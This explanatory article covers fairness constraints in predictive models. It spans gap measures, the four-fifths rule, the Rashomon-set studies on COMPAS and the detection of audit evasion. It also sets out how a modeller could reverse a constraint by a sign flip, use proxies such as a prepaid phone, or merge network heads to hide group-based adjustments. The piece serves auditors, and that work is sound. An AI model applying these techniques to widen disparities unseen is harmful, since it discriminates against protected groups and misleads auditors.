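# Reversed fairness constraints: how a modeller could widen group disparities, and how held-out tests and audits detect it

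## What is a fairness constraint, and how is a model's fairness measured?

A fairness constraint is a condition that a developer adds to the training of a predictive model so that the model treats different groups of people similarly. Lenders use such models to decide on mortgages, and courts use them to assess defendants before trial. The models learn from past records, so they can repeat past unfair treatment of a group. Deleting race or sex from the inputs does not prevent this, because other inputs, such as a postcode, often correlate with them. In the 2010s, computer scientists therefore began adding fairness constraints to training. A developer can also use the same mathematics to find a model that treats groups as differently as possible with little loss of accuracy.

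### Measuring the gap

Suppose a bank tests a lending model on the old applications of 1,400 past borrowers, 1,000 in group A and 400 in group B. The bank knows who repaid and checks whom the model would approve. Group B is the protected group, meaning a set of people, defined by a trait such as sex, race or age, whom a decision system should not disadvantage.

| | Group A | Group B (protected) |
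|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 400 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 600 | 200 |
| – of these, approved by the model | 540 | 160 |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 400 | 200 |
| – of these, approved by the model | 60 | 8 |
| All approvals | 600 | 168 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Here it is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, for group A and 168 out of 400, or 42%, for group B. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates, here 18 percentage points. If the gap is zero, knowing a borrower's group doesn't help predict whether they will be approved.

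The equal opportunity gap allows for differences in how often the groups repaid. It compares selection rates only among people who merit the favourable decision according to the recorded outcome, in this case the borrowers who repaid. The model approves 540 of 600 such borrowers in group A (90%) and 160 of 200 in group B (80%), so the gap is 10 points. A stricter standard, equalized odds, also requires equal selection rates among borrowers who defaulted. The model fails this requirement too, approving 15% of defaulters in group A and 4% in group B.

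The choice of which gap to measure depends largely on how reliable the recorded outcome is. Whether someone repaid a loan is a fairly hard fact, but a manager's past judgement of who was a good employee is less certain and may be biased. A measure that treats such judgements as the definition of merit inherits any bias in them. For these cases, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, recommend comparing the groups' selection rates, but warn that this comparison can mislead where reliable outcomes exist.

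American regulators compare selection rates using a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. It comes from the 1978 guidelines on hiring tests of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which polices discrimination at work. Federal agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). In the example, the ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, so the model fails. It would pass with 192 approvals in group B instead of 168.

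The rule covers employment, not lending, though researchers use it as a general yardstick. A difference smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. An employer can also defend a procedure that fails the test by showing that it validly predicts job performance.

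The guidelines may not last much longer. According to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, a June 2026 Justice Department opinion concluded that their framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, and the government's personnel office dropped its references to them from July 31. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has submitted a proposal to rescind them for White House review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective from January 2027, but the agency had not issued one when the National Law Review described the plan. An auditor can still compute the ratio whatever its legal standing.

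### Putting a limit on the gap

In ordinary training, a program searches a family of possible models for the one that makes the fewest errors on past cases. The bank's model makes 168 errors on its 1,400 borrowers, an error rate of 12%. It turns away 100 who repaid and approves 68 who defaulted. The search doesn't take groups into account, so the gap between them is whatever the model with the fewest errors happens to produce.

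There are two usual ways to bring the gap in. One is a hard limit:

minimise error, subject to gap ≤ ε

The other is a penalty:

minimise error + λ × gap

The number ε (epsilon) is the largest gap that the developer will accept. The number λ (lambda) is a price on the gap. Say the search has turned up three candidate models, the first of them the bank's own:

| Model | Error | Demographic parity gap | Error + 0.1 × gap | Error + 0.5 × gap |
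|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 18 points | 13.8% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 9 points | 13.4% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 2 points | 14.2% | 15.0% |

With no limit on the gap, the developer chooses model 1, the most accurate. Setting ε at 10 points rules out model 1 and makes model 2 the most accurate model allowed, while setting it at 5 points allows only model 3. The penalty can lead to the same choices. At λ = 0.1, the developer will accept one more percentage point of error to narrow the gap by ten points, and model 2 has the lowest total of error and penalty. At λ = 0.5, model 3 has the lowest total. Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty, which leaves ordinary training.

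The two forms are closely related, since the standard way to solve a problem with a hard limit is to turn the limit into a penalty and search for the right weight. But the limit ε is easier to use, because a manager or regulator can read it directly as the number of percentage points of difference allowed between groups. The effect of a given penalty weight λ depends on the data and the model, so developers usually find a suitable value by trial and error.

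### The tools that made constraints routine

Selection rates are awkward to optimise. When a program adjusts a model slightly, usually nobody crosses the line between approval and refusal, the rates do not move, and the program gets no hint about which way to go next. Zafar and colleagues got round this with a substitute. Many simple models, logistic regression among them, give each applicant a score, and the line where the score is zero (the decision boundary) separates approvals from refusals. Instead of counting who falls on each side, Zafar and colleagues measured the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary:

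(1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ

N is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 or 0 according to person i's group, z̄ is the average of the zᵢ, and dᵢ is person i's distance from the boundary, positive on the approval side and negative on the other. If one group tends to sit further towards refusal, the covariance is far from zero. The constraint keeps it between −c and c, where c is a threshold the developer picks. The covariance changes smoothly as the model changes, so standard software can handle it. The finished model does not need anyone's group as an input when it makes a decision.

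Zafar and colleagues tested the method on census records of 45,222 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year, and on records of 41,188 bank customers, predicting who would take out a term deposit. Tightening the covariance limit c brought the groups' selection rates closer together, often with a small loss of accuracy. In the census data, the constrained models gave the favourable label to more women and fewer men, while in the bank data they only reduced the number of favourable labels in the group that had been selected more often. The covariance is a proxy for the ratio of selection rates, and the researchers observed the link between the two in their data but did not derive it.

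The same work also gives a version with the objective and constraint swapped, for firms that can justify some disparity by business need. It minimises the covariance while keeping the model's loss, the training measure of how badly it predicts, to at most (1 + γ) times that of the best unconstrained model. With γ = 0.05, the developer accepts up to 5% more loss to make the model as fair as possible. A reversed constraint keeps the same limit on loss but maximises the disparity.

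The covariance method works for one family of models. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that works with any learning program that accepts weighted training cases, such as one that builds decision trees, without changing the program itself. In each round, the algorithm trains a model, checks which fairness limits it breaks, and increases the penalties for breaking them. It then converts these into penalties on individual training cases for the next round. If too few people in group B get loans, for example, the next round penalizes approvals less in group B and more in group A. The result is a mixture of the models from all the rounds, and each decision comes from one of them drawn at random. A developer who wants a single fixed model can instead try a range of penalties and keep the model with the best compromise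 between accuracy and fairness. The code was released as Fairlearn, an open-source library.

Agarwal and colleagues tested it on four data sets covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupation. The models they compared differed much less in error than in the size of their gaps. Almost every method could remove a large part of the disparity with little effect on accuracy, with Dutch census data as the main exception. Accuracy alone therefore does little to limit how small or large the gap can be.

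*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) notes that demographic parity requires groups' selection rates to be equal, not merely within ε of each other. Allowing some slack can change the resulting model in ways that are hard to foresee, and a very small ε can make the problem numerically unstable. For neural networks, limits and penalties are also not automatically equivalent. Barthakur and Chamon prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently flexible network can still come close to meeting an exact equality on new cases. Their algorithm raises or lowers the penalty weights during training according to how far each group's rate is from its target. A developer can set the target to parity or prescribe a particular selection rate for each group.

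### Who builds the model and who checks it

The modeller is the person or firm that builds the model. The modeller chooses the training data (the past cases the model learns from), the fairness measure, and the value of ε or λ. An auditor is someone else who independently examines the model's decisions.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes an auditor who sees each person's protected traits, their true outcome and the model's decision. The auditor does not see the model's other inputs and may not know that they exist, as when a credit-scoring company buys consumer data. The traits, outcomes and decisions are enough to fill in the table above and compute every gap in it. Without the outcomes, the auditor could still compare selection rates but could not measure equal opportunity.

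A model can satisfy a fairness limit on the cases it learned from and break it on new ones, so both parties need held-out data, which the modeller keeps out of training and model selection and uses only to test the finished model. Agarwal and colleagues held out a quarter of each data set, and Zafar and colleagues held out 30%. The size of each group matters as well as the total. In the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, the uncertainty about a group's rate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of people in that group, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many people. In the census data used by Zafar and colleagues, one racial category made up 0.8% of the cases. It was too small for a good estimate, and their method never quite equalised its selection rate with those of the other categories.

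### Why a gap is not proof of wrongdoing

A perfect model for the bank would approve everyone who repaid and nobody who defaulted, which means 60% of group A and 50% of group B. It would make no errors and have an equal opportunity gap of zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 10 points. Demographic parity therefore rules out a perfect model whenever the groups have different rates of the recorded outcome.

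A similar conflict arises when the model is imperfect. If the bank satisfies equalized odds by approving 90% of those who repaid and 15% of those who defaulted in each group, group B gets 210 approvals. Its selection rate is then 52.5%, still 7.5 points below group A's. Approved borrowers in group B are also less likely to have repaid, at 86% compared with 90% in group A. To close the remaining gap in selection rates, the bank would have to approve another 30 people in group B. If all 30 were defaulters, it would be approving 30% of group B's defaulters, compared with 15% of group A's.

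This is a general problem. Brookings' policy analysis *Fairness in machine learning* cites a 2017 result by Chouldechova that three of the common group measures cannot all hold at once, and notes that the field has no agreed standard for choosing among them. The choice depends on the setting and on what the people involved value. So even when a modeller has honestly satisfied one measure, the model will often show a gap on another.

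A model with small gaps between groups can also treat a subgroup badly. Kearns and colleagues describe a model that approves only black men and white women. In a population split evenly by race and by sex, it approves half of each race and half of each sex, so both gaps are zero, but it approves no black women. Checking combinations of traits would expose this, but the number of combinations doubles with every trait added, and they prove that searching for a badly treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case. Ordinary learning methods did the search well enough on the real data they tried.

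The alternatives available to the modeller are more telling than the size of the gap. Under a provision of the EEOC's guidelines that gets less attention than the four-fifths rule, an employer choosing between two selection procedures that serve it about equally well should use the one with less adverse impact. If the same rule were applied to lending, the bank would struggle to defend choosing model 1, with its 18-point gap, over a model that halved the gap while adding half a point of error. That choice would still not show that anyone at the bank had wanted the larger gap.

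## How is a fairness constraint reversed, and how far can the gap grow?

A modeller who did want the larger gap would have to change very little. An ordinary fairness constraint has the form

minimise error, subject to gap ≤ ε

Under a reversed constraint, the training program looks for the widest gap among the models that are accurate enough:

maximise gap, subject to error ≤ benchmark error + tolerance

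The last term is the loss tolerance, which is how much predictive performance the modeller will give up relative to a benchmark model. The benchmark can be the most accurate model available or one already in use.

The reversed problem swaps the roles of error and gap, and replaces "minimise" with "maximise". The swap is harmless on its own, since the swapped version by Zafar and colleagues still minimises the disparity. The harm comes from maximising the gap, which can be done in a program by adding a single minus sign, because maximising the gap is the same as minimising its negative.

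A modeller can reverse the penalty form, error + λ × gap, just as easily by making λ negative, so that a wider gap lowers the total being minimised. At λ = −0.1, widening the gap by ten percentage points offsets one more percentage point of error.

Fairness constraints usually limit the size of the gap whichever group is behind, so a reversed constraint must also specify which group to favour. To disadvantage the protected group, a modeller has to maximise the other group's selection rate minus the protected group's.

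### Four invented models

Suppose a lender's search has produced four candidate models. All the numbers here are invented.

| Model | Accuracy | Selection rates (others / protected group) | Gap | Error + 0.5 × gap | Error − 0.1 × gap | Error − 0.5 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.820 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.220 | 0.172 | 0.140 |
| B | 0.815 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.195 | 0.183 | 0.175 |
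| C | 0.815 | 0.53 / 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.270 | 0.168 | 0.100 |
| D | 0.800 | 0.56 / 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.330 | 0.174 | 0.070 |

With no constraint, the lender picks model A, the most accurate. A fairness constraint that caps the gap at 0.05 leaves only model B. With the constraint reversed, the search picks the model with the widest gap among those whose accuracy is within 0.01 of A's, which means at least 0.810. Models A, B and C qualify, and C has the widest gap of the three. Model D would widen the gap to 0.26, but it is excluded because its accuracy is 0.020 below A's.

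Models B and C are equally accurate, and both are about as accurate as A. A manager who looks only at accuracy therefore cannot tell B, the fairest candidate, from C, the one that the reversed search chose. But the protected group's selection rate is 96% of the other group's under B, 84% under A and 68% under C, so only C would fail the four-fifths rule.

The last three columns show the penalty form, which selects the model with the lowest total. A penalty of 0.5 on the gap selects B, a reward of 0.1 selects C and a reward of 0.5 selects D. Unlike a hard limit on error, the reward does not cap how much accuracy the search can give up, and a large enough reward would favour a model that decided by group alone.

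### What an accuracy limit still allows

The loss tolerance keeps the model accurate enough to look competent, and it also limits the harm. To widen the gap, the modeller has to change decisions about particular people, and each change away from the best guess reduces accuracy. The limit is tight when the benchmark is nearly perfect and loosens as the benchmark's errors increase.

The bank in the earlier example could have a much wider approval gap at the same accuracy. Its model makes 168 errors and has a gap of 18 points. If all 168 errors were refusals of people in group B who would have repaid, the bank would approve only 32 of that group's 400 members, or 8%, against 60% of group A, a gap of 52 points. If all 168 were approvals of group B's defaulters, group B would be 32 points ahead.

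Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out this boundary for any population with two groups. They measure a model's usefulness to the firm as the share of good applicants approved minus a multiple of the share of bad applicants approved. On a graph of the gap against usefulness, the achievable combinations fill a polygon that narrows to one point at perfect accuracy. Above a certain level of usefulness, a firm cannot reach a gap of zero without giving up some usefulness. With the multiple set to 1, that level is 0.93 for the bank's borrowers. The bank's model scores 0.76, so in principle a model with no gap could serve the bank at least as well.

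Only someone who already knows who will repay could reach the corners of the polygon. No modeller knows this, so a real model can reach only part of the area, and how much is an empirical question. Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a fairer model of equal usefulness exists is computationally hard in the worst case. However, a firm with full information about the population can feasibly find a close approximation to the fairest one.

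### Searching the set of good models in both directions

All the models within the loss tolerance make up the set of good models. Researchers also call it the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give believable but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) were the first to fully demonstrate a search through the set of good models for both the smallest and the largest gap between groups. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), Coker, Rudin and King introduced a related idea in 2021, "hacking intervals", which measure the range of a statistic across such a set.

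Coston and colleagues define the gap as a difference in average predictions, which suits tools that produce a risk score instead of a yes or no:

disparity = average score in group 1 − average score in group 0

They then minimise or maximise it, subject to

loss ≤ (1 + δ) × loss of the benchmark model

where δ is the loss tolerance as a fraction. This is a stricter way to count than the one in the four-model example. A tolerance of 1% of model A's error would allow an error of 0.1818 at most, and both B and C would drop out. Some studies define the tolerance relative to the benchmark's loss and others in percentage points of accuracy, so two studies that both report "1%" may be describing very different sets.

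Coston and colleagues adapted the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues to run the search. Their algorithm optimises the disparity and raises a penalty when a model breaks a limit on loss, rather than a fairness limit. It handles scores by treating each one as a series of yes-or-no decisions at different cut-offs. It first produces a random mixture of many models, which a further step reduces to a mixture of at most two.

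For model families that are not too complex, the search provably comes close to the best achievable disparity and exceeds the loss limit only slightly. Both errors shrink as the data grow, and the error in the disparity depends on the number of people in each group. The search needs only the benchmark's average loss, not its individual predictions or its workings. It also takes little computing time. In the experiment on race described below, a maximising run took about 24 minutes on a 2012 laptop.

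### The COMPAS experiment

COMPAS is a commercial tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it using up to 137 pieces of information about each person. The news organisation ProPublica published data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and researchers have used this data heavily since.

Coston and colleagues split the 7,214 records at random into equal training and test sets. Their models were logistic regressions with two inputs, the defendant's age and number of prior offences. Race was not an input, and the search used it only to compute the gap. The loss tolerance was 1% of COMPAS's training loss. Risk scores ran from 0 to 1, and a positive gap means that black defendants received higher scores on average than white defendants.

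| Gap in average predicted risk, black minus white defendants | Smallest in the set | Largest in the set | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Defendants who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Defendants who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

The first row corresponds to demographic parity. With these two inputs, a modeller could have built a model that performed about as well as COMPAS but scored black defendants 6 points lower than white defendants on average, or 12 points higher. The third row is closest to equal opportunity, since low risk is the favourable result and people who did not reoffend merited it according to the record. Its range is less than half as wide and excludes zero. Among defendants who did not reoffend, every good model in this family gave black defendants higher average scores than white defendants, so a modeller could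 shrink that gap but not remove it within the tolerance.

On all three measures, COMPAS had a wider gap than the model that Coston and colleagues built to make the gap as wide as possible. This was possible because their search covered only logistic regressions on age and prior offences, while COMPAS draws on far more information and may not be a logistic regression. The upper end of the range is therefore the widest gap for one kind of model, and another kind can exceed it.

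The result still counts against COMPAS. Models with similar or better performance and much smaller gaps were available, so it is hard to defend the tool's disparity as necessary for accuracy. But the result is not evidence that Northpointe set out to widen the gap, since a firm that never looked at the gap could end up with the same one.

COMPAS had a test loss of 0.102, while the model with the widest gap among all defendants had a test loss of 0.067, about a third lower. If the loss limit had been holding the gap down, the search should have accepted a higher loss to widen it further. The gap therefore probably stopped at 0.120 because the family of models was narrow or because the search stopped short of the true maximum. The choice of benchmark also matters, since a model measured against COMPAS could have a loss 50% higher than this one and still count as good.

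The range was far wider when the researchers compared defendants younger than 25 with older ones. The gap in average risk ran from −0.296 to 0.433, and the COMPAS gap of 0.173 fell inside that range. The range was probably wider because age was one of the two inputs, so the model could use it directly. The losses of the two extreme models, 0.096 and 0.097, were much closer to the limit this time.

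The data also have serious gaps. They exclude defendants who remained in jail, and the analysis ignores how long people were jailed before release. Coston and colleagues justify ignoring jail time by citing earlier work that accounted for it and reached equivalent conclusions about COMPAS. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, note that COMPAS uses re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, and that arrest rates often differ between groups. Any errors in this recorded outcome also affect the second and third rows of the table.

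### How the range depends on the tolerance

A second experiment by Coston and colleagues shows how the gap changes as the tolerance grows, though it only covers narrowing the gap. They predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 communities and compared mostly white communities with mostly non-white ones. The most accurate linear model had a gap of 0.339 in its average predictions. The gap fell to 0.299 with a tolerance of 1%, 0.286 with 5% and 0.266 with 10%. The first 1% narrowed the gap more than the next 9% did, as one would expect if the search first changes the predictions that narrow the gap most for the least loss of accuracy.

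For simple enough models, researchers can list every model whose error is within a set tolerance and read off the range of disparities. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, did this for short chains of if-then rules on the COMPAS data, measuring the tolerance from the error of the best rule list rather than that of COMPAS. Within one percentage point, the smallest gap in selection rates by race was about 0.10, and a gap of 0.02 required a tolerance of seven points. At ten points, the set included a model that predicts nobody will reoffend, so a tolerance that large hardly tests competence.

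They also found that, among rule lists within one point of the best error, switching to another could change 11% of all predictions, and 29% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one. This gives a modeller a lot of room to choose whose predictions change.

Other data sets show the same pattern as COMPAS. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained the same kind of model on different small samples. For many data sets and methods, the gap in selection rates varied significantly more than accuracy did. The researchers weren't steering the models towards a wide or narrow gap, so equally accurate models can have noticeably different gaps by chance alone.

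### How likely is an extreme model to arise by accident?

An auditor should interpret a wide gap in light of how good models are distributed across the range. If they are spread evenly, the modeller may have arrived at one near the top by chance. If nearly all of them cluster in the middle, someone should explain how the modeller arrived at an extreme one.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, study this for the largest possible set of good models. They treat a model as nothing more than a list of yes-or-no decisions about N people, which gives 2 to the power N possible models. The benchmark is an ideal model that knows each person's true probability p of the good outcome and says yes whenever p is above one half. Every other model is a set of changes to those decisions. Changing the decision about one person adds, on average,

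|2p − 1|

errors. For a borrower with a 55% chance of repaying, a change costs 0.1 errors, and for one with a 95% chance it costs 0.9. A model is in the set if its changes add up to no more than N times the tolerance.

This explains why a small tolerance can produce a large gap. Suppose 60 of the bank's 400 applicants in group B each have a 55% chance of repaying. Refusing them all would add about 6 expected errors among 1,400 people, raising the error rate by 0.4 percentage points, and would lower group B's selection rate by 15 points. Changes in the smaller group also widen the gap most, because each person makes up a larger share of that group.

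Finding the fairest model then becomes a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The weight of each change is the error it adds, and its value is how much it reduces the gap. Knapsack problems are hard in general, but for demographic parity every useful change within a group has the same value, so a computer can quickly find the exact answer by sorting people by the error each change would add. The same calculation would work equally well for widening the gap, although Dai and colleagues searched only for smaller gaps.

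They tried the method on three standard data sets about credit, income and health, with between 1,000 and 184,308 people in each. Because the true probabilities are unknown, they estimated them with logistic regression, and found no notable difference when they used another method. Eliminating the demographic parity gap reduced accuracy by less than half a point in the credit and health data, and by slightly more than two points in the income data.

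Models drawn at random from the set had much larger gaps than the fairest model at the same tolerance. In the credit data, choosing the fairest of about 40 random models at a two-point tolerance would cut the gap by 46%. In the health data, choosing the fairest of many random models did little to reduce the gap unless the researchers restricted the draws to ordinary linear models.

By the same logic, a modeller who considers only accuracy is unlikely to produce the widest possible gap, which gives some reason to investigate an extreme model. That reason is weak because real training does not draw models at random. It can favour one end of the range without anyone intending it, for instance when past records are skewed. The theory also counts every possible list of decisions, including many that no learning program would produce, so its extremes lie beyond what a modeller could reach in practice.

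Dai and colleagues prove two further results for large data sets, assuming that people's probabilities vary smoothly and that the tolerance is small. The number of good models grows exponentially with the number of people, and it grows faster when the tolerance is larger. Almost all of these models have nearly the largest error the tolerance allows. In this idealised setting, at least, an auditor could therefore learn nothing from the fact that a model's error is right at the limit.

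### Why auditors run the same search

An auditor can look for the widest gap to learn how much disparity a check on accuracy alone would let through, before anyone has examined a particular model. If the widest gap among sufficiently accurate models is small, the accuracy check gives some protection. If the range is as wide as the one for age in the COMPAS data, the check gives almost none, and the auditor has to measure the gap directly. Coston and colleagues designed their method partly so that an auditor could see where an existing model falls between the two extremes of this range.

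The smallest gap matters more in an American disparate impact case, where a plaintiff challenges a policy for its unequal results. According to Laufer and colleagues, the plaintiff first shows a disparity, and the firm then argues that a business need justifies it. The plaintiff can respond with an alternative that serves the firm equally well and has less disparate impact, which is what the minimising search is meant to find.

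Later methods have made both searches more exact. The COMPAS search used a smooth measure of loss, which only approximates the number of wrong decisions. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) presents a method that counts actual errors while finding the smallest and largest gaps. It also examines how the range of gaps changes when the modeller may use only a few inputs.

Singh and Castillo built on that method to study RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. An outside audit had found that its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags, differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. Using records of 17,542 releases, Singh and Castillo found models that were more accurate than RisCanvi and had smaller differences in error rates between groups. The good models they found agreed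 about individual prisoners much more often than in the theoretical worst case. A large set of good models therefore does not always give a modeller much freedom over who gets which decision, and an auditor has to measure that freedom for each data set.

### Outsiders who corrupt the training data

Someone who doesn't control the training program may still be able to widen the gap by corrupting part of the training data. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, demonstrated an attack that targeted the covariance between group and decision, the kind of term Zafar and colleagues had used as a fairness constraint. Theorists have also studied how much accuracy a fairness-constrained learner loses when an adversary controls a small share of its data. Konstantinov and Lampert showed in 2021 that when one group is much smaller than the other,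 the loss can be serious however small that share is. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, showed that the loss can be smaller if the learner makes some decisions at random. Under demographic parity, it is then at most roughly proportional to the corrupted share, which is as good as a learner can do without any fairness constraint. Under equal opportunity, it can grow with the square root of that share, so corrupting 1% of the data could reduce accuracy by something like 10% instead of 1%. Under equalized odds, the loss can still be large at any level of corruption. Small groups are the most exposed, since by Blum and colleagues' bound, corrupting 1% of the data can shift a model's apparent selection rate by at most 2 points for a group that makes up half the population, but by up to 17 points for one that makes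 up a twentieth.

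## Can the reversal be hidden by withholding group membership from the model?

In the COMPAS experiment, the search used race to compute the gap, but the finished models ran without race as an input. A firm that reversed a fairness constraint in the same way could truthfully tell an auditor that its model never receives anyone's race or sex.

Most ordinary fairness tools also withhold group membership from the finished model. American law restricts decisions based on a protected trait ("disparate treatment") as well as disparate impact, so designers have tried to narrow gaps without giving the model the trait. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes a class of such methods. The method of Agarwal and colleagues requires group membership only during training, and the version in AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, drops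 the protected attribute from the inputs by default. One exception, in Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide, adjusts an existing model's decisions and takes each person's group as an input.

### How a proxy replaces the group

A proxy is an input that correlates with group membership well enough to stand in for it. In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them in the protected group. In each group, 200 applicants are strong (a 90% chance of repaying), 100 are borderline (55%) and 200 are weak (20%). The application form records whether the applicant has a prepaid phone. In the protected group 80% do, compared with 10% of the others, and having one is unrelated to repayment.

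| Decision rule | Others approved | Protected group approved | Gap | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong and borderline applicants | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 21.0% |
| Same, but refuse borderline applicants in the protected group | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 22.0% |
| Same, but refuse borderline applicants with prepaid phones | 58% | 44% | 14 points | 21.9% |
| Same, but refuse everyone with a prepaid phone | 54% | 12% | 42 points | 36.3% |

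The first rule is the most accurate and has no gap. With a loss tolerance of one percentage point, a reversed constraint could lead the search to the second rule if the model received group membership. Without group membership, the search could still reach the third rule, which produces most of the same gap from the phone alone.

The third rule is no accident of the example. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out the best possible model when a developer trades accuracy against the gap in selection rates. It approves anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds a personal cut-off:

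cut-off = c + k × (r − s)

Here c is the normal cut-off, r is the probability that someone with these inputs belongs to the protected group, s is that group's share of all applicants, and k sets how strongly the gap counts. A negative k lowers the cut-off for people who probably belong to the protected group, as a fairness constraint would if that group were behind, and a positive k raises it. The result holds for either sign, so the best model under a reversed constraint also relies on an estimate of group membership. In the example, 89% of applicants with prepaid phones belong to the protected group, against 18% of the rest. With c at 50% and k at 0.2, the cut-off is about 58% for applicants with prepaid phones and 44% for the rest, and borderline applicants fall between these cut-offs. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives the same kind of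 person-by-person correction for several protected traits at once.

If the other inputs reveal group membership exactly, a model that isn't given it can carry out any policy that a model given it could. Lipton and colleagues think this is unlikely, but say it matters especially if the practitioner intends to discriminate. Inputs commonly reveal the group only in part, which makes the hidden reversal less efficient. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for given selection rates in two groups, a rule that uses the group directly is at least as accurate as one that does not. In the example, each point of gap adds 0.5 expected errors with the direct rule and about 0.64 with the rule that uses the phone instead.

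Using a proxy for group membership also affects people outside the targeted group and misses some inside it. The third rule refuses 10 borderline applicants outside the protected group and spares 20 inside it. Lipton and colleagues found the same kind of error when the aim was fairness. They used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme that had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, and simulated past bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained a model with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues. The remaining inputs predicted gender only slightly better than chance, but the constraint still changed decisions mostly according to how male or female an applicant's record looked. Of the 43 students who lost a place because of the constraint, 5 were women, all with records that resembled men's.

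An auditor can look for these misfires, in which two applicants with the same prospects of repaying get different decisions because of an input that does not help predict repayment. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers using such methods have an incentive to add inputs that predict the group and not the outcome, since these make the constraint work better. Developers would have the same incentive if the constraint were reversed. An auditor therefore has reason to ask why a model uses such an input, though a genuine fairness constraint could also explain it.

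### What a fairness penalty does inside a neural network

In a neural network, the proxy may be a pattern spread over thousands of internal values rather than a single input. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (NeurIPS 2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues looked for such patterns in networks trained to satisfy demographic parity. They used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with traits such as "smiling", "young" and "male". They formed 72 pairs from nine of these traits, with one trait in each pair to be predicted and the other treated as the protected attribute. For each pair, they trained a standard image network, ResNet50, at twelve strengths of fairness penalty.

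They then froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the protected attribute from the network's last internal layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe's accuracy tended to rise with the strength of the penalty, although one might expect a fairer network to hold less information about the group. The trend was statistically significant in 62 pairs. When the network predicted "attractive" and the protected attribute was "male", the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight points, to 98%. The pattern was less consistent when they used a smaller network and changed the training labels instead of adding a penalty. Some pairs showed no clear trend, and one showed a firm trend in the opposite direction.

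A group signal inside a network need not affect its decisions. To test whether it did, Lohaus and colleagues built a second kind of network with two outputs, or heads. One head scores the target trait, f(x), and the other predicts the protected attribute, g(x). A weighted sum gives the decision score:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁ × g(x) + a₂

The group adjustment is explicit here, and a₁ sets its size and direction. But the two heads can be merged into one, which gives the network the same architecture as an ordinary one. An auditor who inspects only the architecture would then miss the adjustment.

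Lohaus and colleagues chose the weights so that this sum copied the decisions of a network trained with the fairness penalty. For the "attractive" task, the copy agreed with the original about as often as two networks trained from different random starting points agree with each other. The researchers then replaced each person's group score with the typical score of the other group. In copies of the fairest networks, this changed the decision for up to about 30% of people, whereas retraining from a new random start changed only about 7% of decisions.

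Lohaus and colleagues acknowledge that they could not say that a particular person had been treated differently because of gender, since retraining also changes decisions. They also could not tell whether different treatment was occurring on the "smiling" task, where the penalty narrowed the gap only from about 15 points to 10 and the swap changed few decisions. They do not claim that every fairness method behaves this way. Faces are also an easy case, because gender is usually visible in a photograph, whereas the admissions records held little trace of it.

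### Looking for the same signal after a reversal

By Menon and Williamson's formula, a better estimate of group membership lets a model widen or narrow the gap further for the same loss of accuracy. Training with a reversed constraint should therefore favour networks that encode group membership, as training with a fairness constraint does. This is an inference, because Lohaus and colleagues did not train networks to widen a gap.

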